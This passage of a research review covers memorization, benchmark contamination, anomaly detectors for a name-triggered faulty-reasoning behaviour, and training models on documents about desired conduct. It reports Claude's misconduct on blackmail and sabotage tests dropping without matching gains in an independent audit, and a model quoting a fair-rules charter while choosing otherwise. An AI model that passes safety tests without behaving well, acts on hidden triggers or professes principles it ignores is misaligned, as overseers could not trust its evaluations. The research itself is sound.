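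No detector worked well for every model and task. For Llama 3.1 8B, one detector ranked a random Bob prompt as more unusual than a random Alice prompt 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On that model's non-arithmetic tasks, average scores were all below 80%, and many were close to chance. Detection also tended to get harder when the researchers used more names, which suggests that earlier detectors were partly responding to the name rather than the faulty reasoning.

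One method, similar to the original suggestion, counted the autoencoder entries that were active on a new prompt but never on the trusted ones. But Johnston and colleagues used autoencoders trained on the models before fine-tuning, so the dictionaries could not have learned any directions that fine-tuning created. The unusual behavior was also a general rule triggered by a name, not a stored example, so the experiment provides little evidence about datapoint features.

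Zhang and colleagues had more success with image generators, reporting a 96% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate for Stable Diffusion. But even at those rates, most flagged outputs would be false positives if memorization were rare. If one output in 1,000 were memorized, only about 9% of the flagged outputs would be memorized.

Heavy repetition could instead make recall look normal to a detector. The detector learns what is normal from trusted examples, and the model may answer many of those from memory.

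### Test questions in the training data

Researchers use benchmarks to find out whether a model can solve problems it hasn't seen. If the questions were in its training data, a high score may show only that it remembers the answers. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured this on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems that require full written solutions. They trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on web text and added 0 to 3,162 copies of the 5,000-problem test set. They trained one model for each combination of model size and number of copies, at 20 tokens per parameter.

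With ten or fewer copies of the test in the training data, scores stayed near those of uncontaminated models. With around 100 copies, they rose almost to the maximum, though for the largest model 100 copies were only about 2% of the training tokens. When the researchers reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, models trained on up to 316 copies solved almost none of them, and neither did models that had never seen the test.

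These small models could hardly do any mathematics to begin with, so their high scores came almost entirely from recall. A large model can also reason, so its score on a contaminated test would combine reasoning and recall in unknown proportions.

Schaeffer and colleagues also fitted a scaling law to the models' loss on the test solutions, where C is training compute and R is the number of copies:

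L = E(R) + C₀(R) × C^(−α(R))

E(R) is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. It was 3.594 nats without contamination and 0.035 with 316 copies of the test set in the training data. Almost every contaminated model, including those trained with a single copy, had a loss below 3.594, which is lower than the law predicts for unlimited compute on clean data.

The researchers note that this may contradict Huang, Yang and Potts, who found that models can recite very little of a text after seeing it once. But a model can have a lower loss without memorizing particular solutions. One copy of the test set contains 1.4 million tokens of competition mathematics, which is enough to teach a model some of the notation and style.

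Further training can make contaminated results more misleading. Fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems lowered test-set loss for models trained on fewer than ten copies of the test set and raised it for those trained on more. But it lowered loss on problems with changed numbers in 14 of 17 cases. The more heavily contaminated models were getting better at new problems while doing worse on the original test, because they were forgetting its solutions.

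Changing how a model chooses its tokens can help to reveal contamination. At a temperature of 0, it always picks the most probable token, while higher temperatures let it pick less probable ones more often. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models but cut those of heavily contaminated models by up to 40 times. At a temperature of 1, the probability of reproducing a memorized solution of T tokens is

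P(T) = exp(−Σ Lₜ)

where Lₜ is the loss on token t. If the loss is 0.01 nats on every token, the model reproduces a 100-token solution 37% of the time but a 400-token solution only 2% of the time. With enough copies, the loss can fall so fast along the solution that extra length hardly matters, so the check could miss the most thoroughly memorized answers.

Rewording the questions is another check, but it may work less well for large models. Kazdan and colleagues found that stronger models respond similarly to different versions of one text, so a large model might recall an answer from a paraphrase. Changing the numbers in the questions should be more reliable because the remembered answer is then wrong.

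Safety tests have a similar weakness. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) found that training Claude on scenarios resembling Anthropic's tests for blackmail and sabotage reduced misconduct on those tests but not in a separate automated audit. The scenarios were not copies of the test questions, so removing exact duplicates would not have prevented this gap.

### Documents about desired behavior

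Some developers also train models on synthetic documents about how an AI should behave, usually after pretraining and before fine-tuning. A model that sees only a few such documents many times might learn to recite a principle without applying it. Kutasov and colleagues call this a key risk of training Claude on documents about its constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values and character it wants its models to have. The risk is plausible because, in the experiments on invented facts, models trained on one repeated statement of a fact could often state the fact but not use it.

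Kutasov and colleagues found that giving reasons mattered more than demonstrating the right action. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 30 million tokens of conversations in which an assistant avoided misconduct in situations much like the tests, but its misconduct rate fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant's responses also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with 85 million tokens. Just 3 million tokens of advice to people facing ethical dilemmas worked equally well, even though it was much less like the tests.

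Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, had less success with documents. They invented a trading world in which a model assigns crews to jobs, either by following a charter of fair rules or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained GLM-4.5-Air (about 110 billion parameters) on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both policies led to the same choice. In new cases where the policies led to different choices, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When 164 of the fine-tuning examples (2%) favored the cheaper crew over the charter, that rate fell to 13%.

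In these experiments, learning the charter's wording did not determine what the models did. The two versions of the model could discuss the charter equally well and endorsed it about equally often. In a related reinforcement learning experiment, another model sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its reasoning and then chose the cheaper crew anyway.

The documents also did not reliably teach rules that fine-tuning left out. When the fine-tuning examples covered only five of the charter's seven rules, GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two 53% of the time if it had trained on the documents and 19% if it had not. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gains were smaller when the documents described those two rules without showing anyone applying them.

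Lack of variety is an unlikely explanation, because Baines and colleagues generated documents of many types, on different subjects and for different audiences. Varied wording helped models use facts in the earlier experiments, but it doesn't seem to be enough to make a model act on a principle when later training conflicts with it. Most of these results come from a single training run per condition, and the researchers expect that leading developers have better methods.

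None of these studies isolates the effect of repetition. Baines and colleagues varied the total amount of text from 1 million to 1 billion tokens, while Kutasov and colleagues varied its content and amount. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) compares documents with question-and-answer pairs of similar content. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) uses several documents written for each test question, which adds variety but doesn't show what happens when a model sees one document several times. We can reasonably expect a few repeated documents to work worse than many varied ones, but the evidence still comes mainly from experiments on learning facts.

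### Reasons for less concern

Memorized text can be easier to trace to its source than a general habit learned from thousands of documents. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes OLMoTrace, a tool that finds stretches of a model's output that match its training data word for word. The tool needs access to that data and misses paraphrases. Developers may also be able to act before a model memorizes a passage. Eichin and colleagues found that measuring how training updates affect a passage improved predictions of whether a model would memorize it, compared with using the model's loss on the passage alone. The improvement was greatest in larger models and early in training.

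If developers know which documents repeat, they can remove the extra copies before training the next model. This is easier and safer than removing memorized text from a trained model. The edit by Merullo and colleagues had side effects, although *Guess or Recall?* (2025) mentions an experiment in which disabling attention in the highest layers reduced memorization and preserved performance.

Behavioral tests can also reveal problems without any information about a model's features. In the trading experiment, asking the models about the charter did not distinguish the one that followed it from the one that usually ignored it, but watching them assign crews did. The assignment test worked because the researchers used cases in which following the charter and choosing the lowest price led to different assignments. A model that had memorized the right answers to those cases could still have passed.

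Large models may also avoid the range where repetition does the most harm. Strong weight decay limits overfitting, and synthetic text can reduce the need to repeat documents. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own new attempts, so it doesn't see the same wording each time. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on realistic scenarios improved behavior on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas the scenarios didn't cover, and that the gains persisted under adversarial pressure.

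It is less clear whether reinforcement learning preserves what a model learned from documents. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents lasted through reinforcement learning, but Baines and colleagues report that OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that such benefits tend to disappear during training for reasoning. In Baines and colleagues' own trading task, the charter documents raised compliance by 34 percentage points after ordinary fine-tuning but by only 8 after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. In that reinforcement learning, following the charter earned the same reward as choosing the cheapest crew, so the training did not favor the charter.
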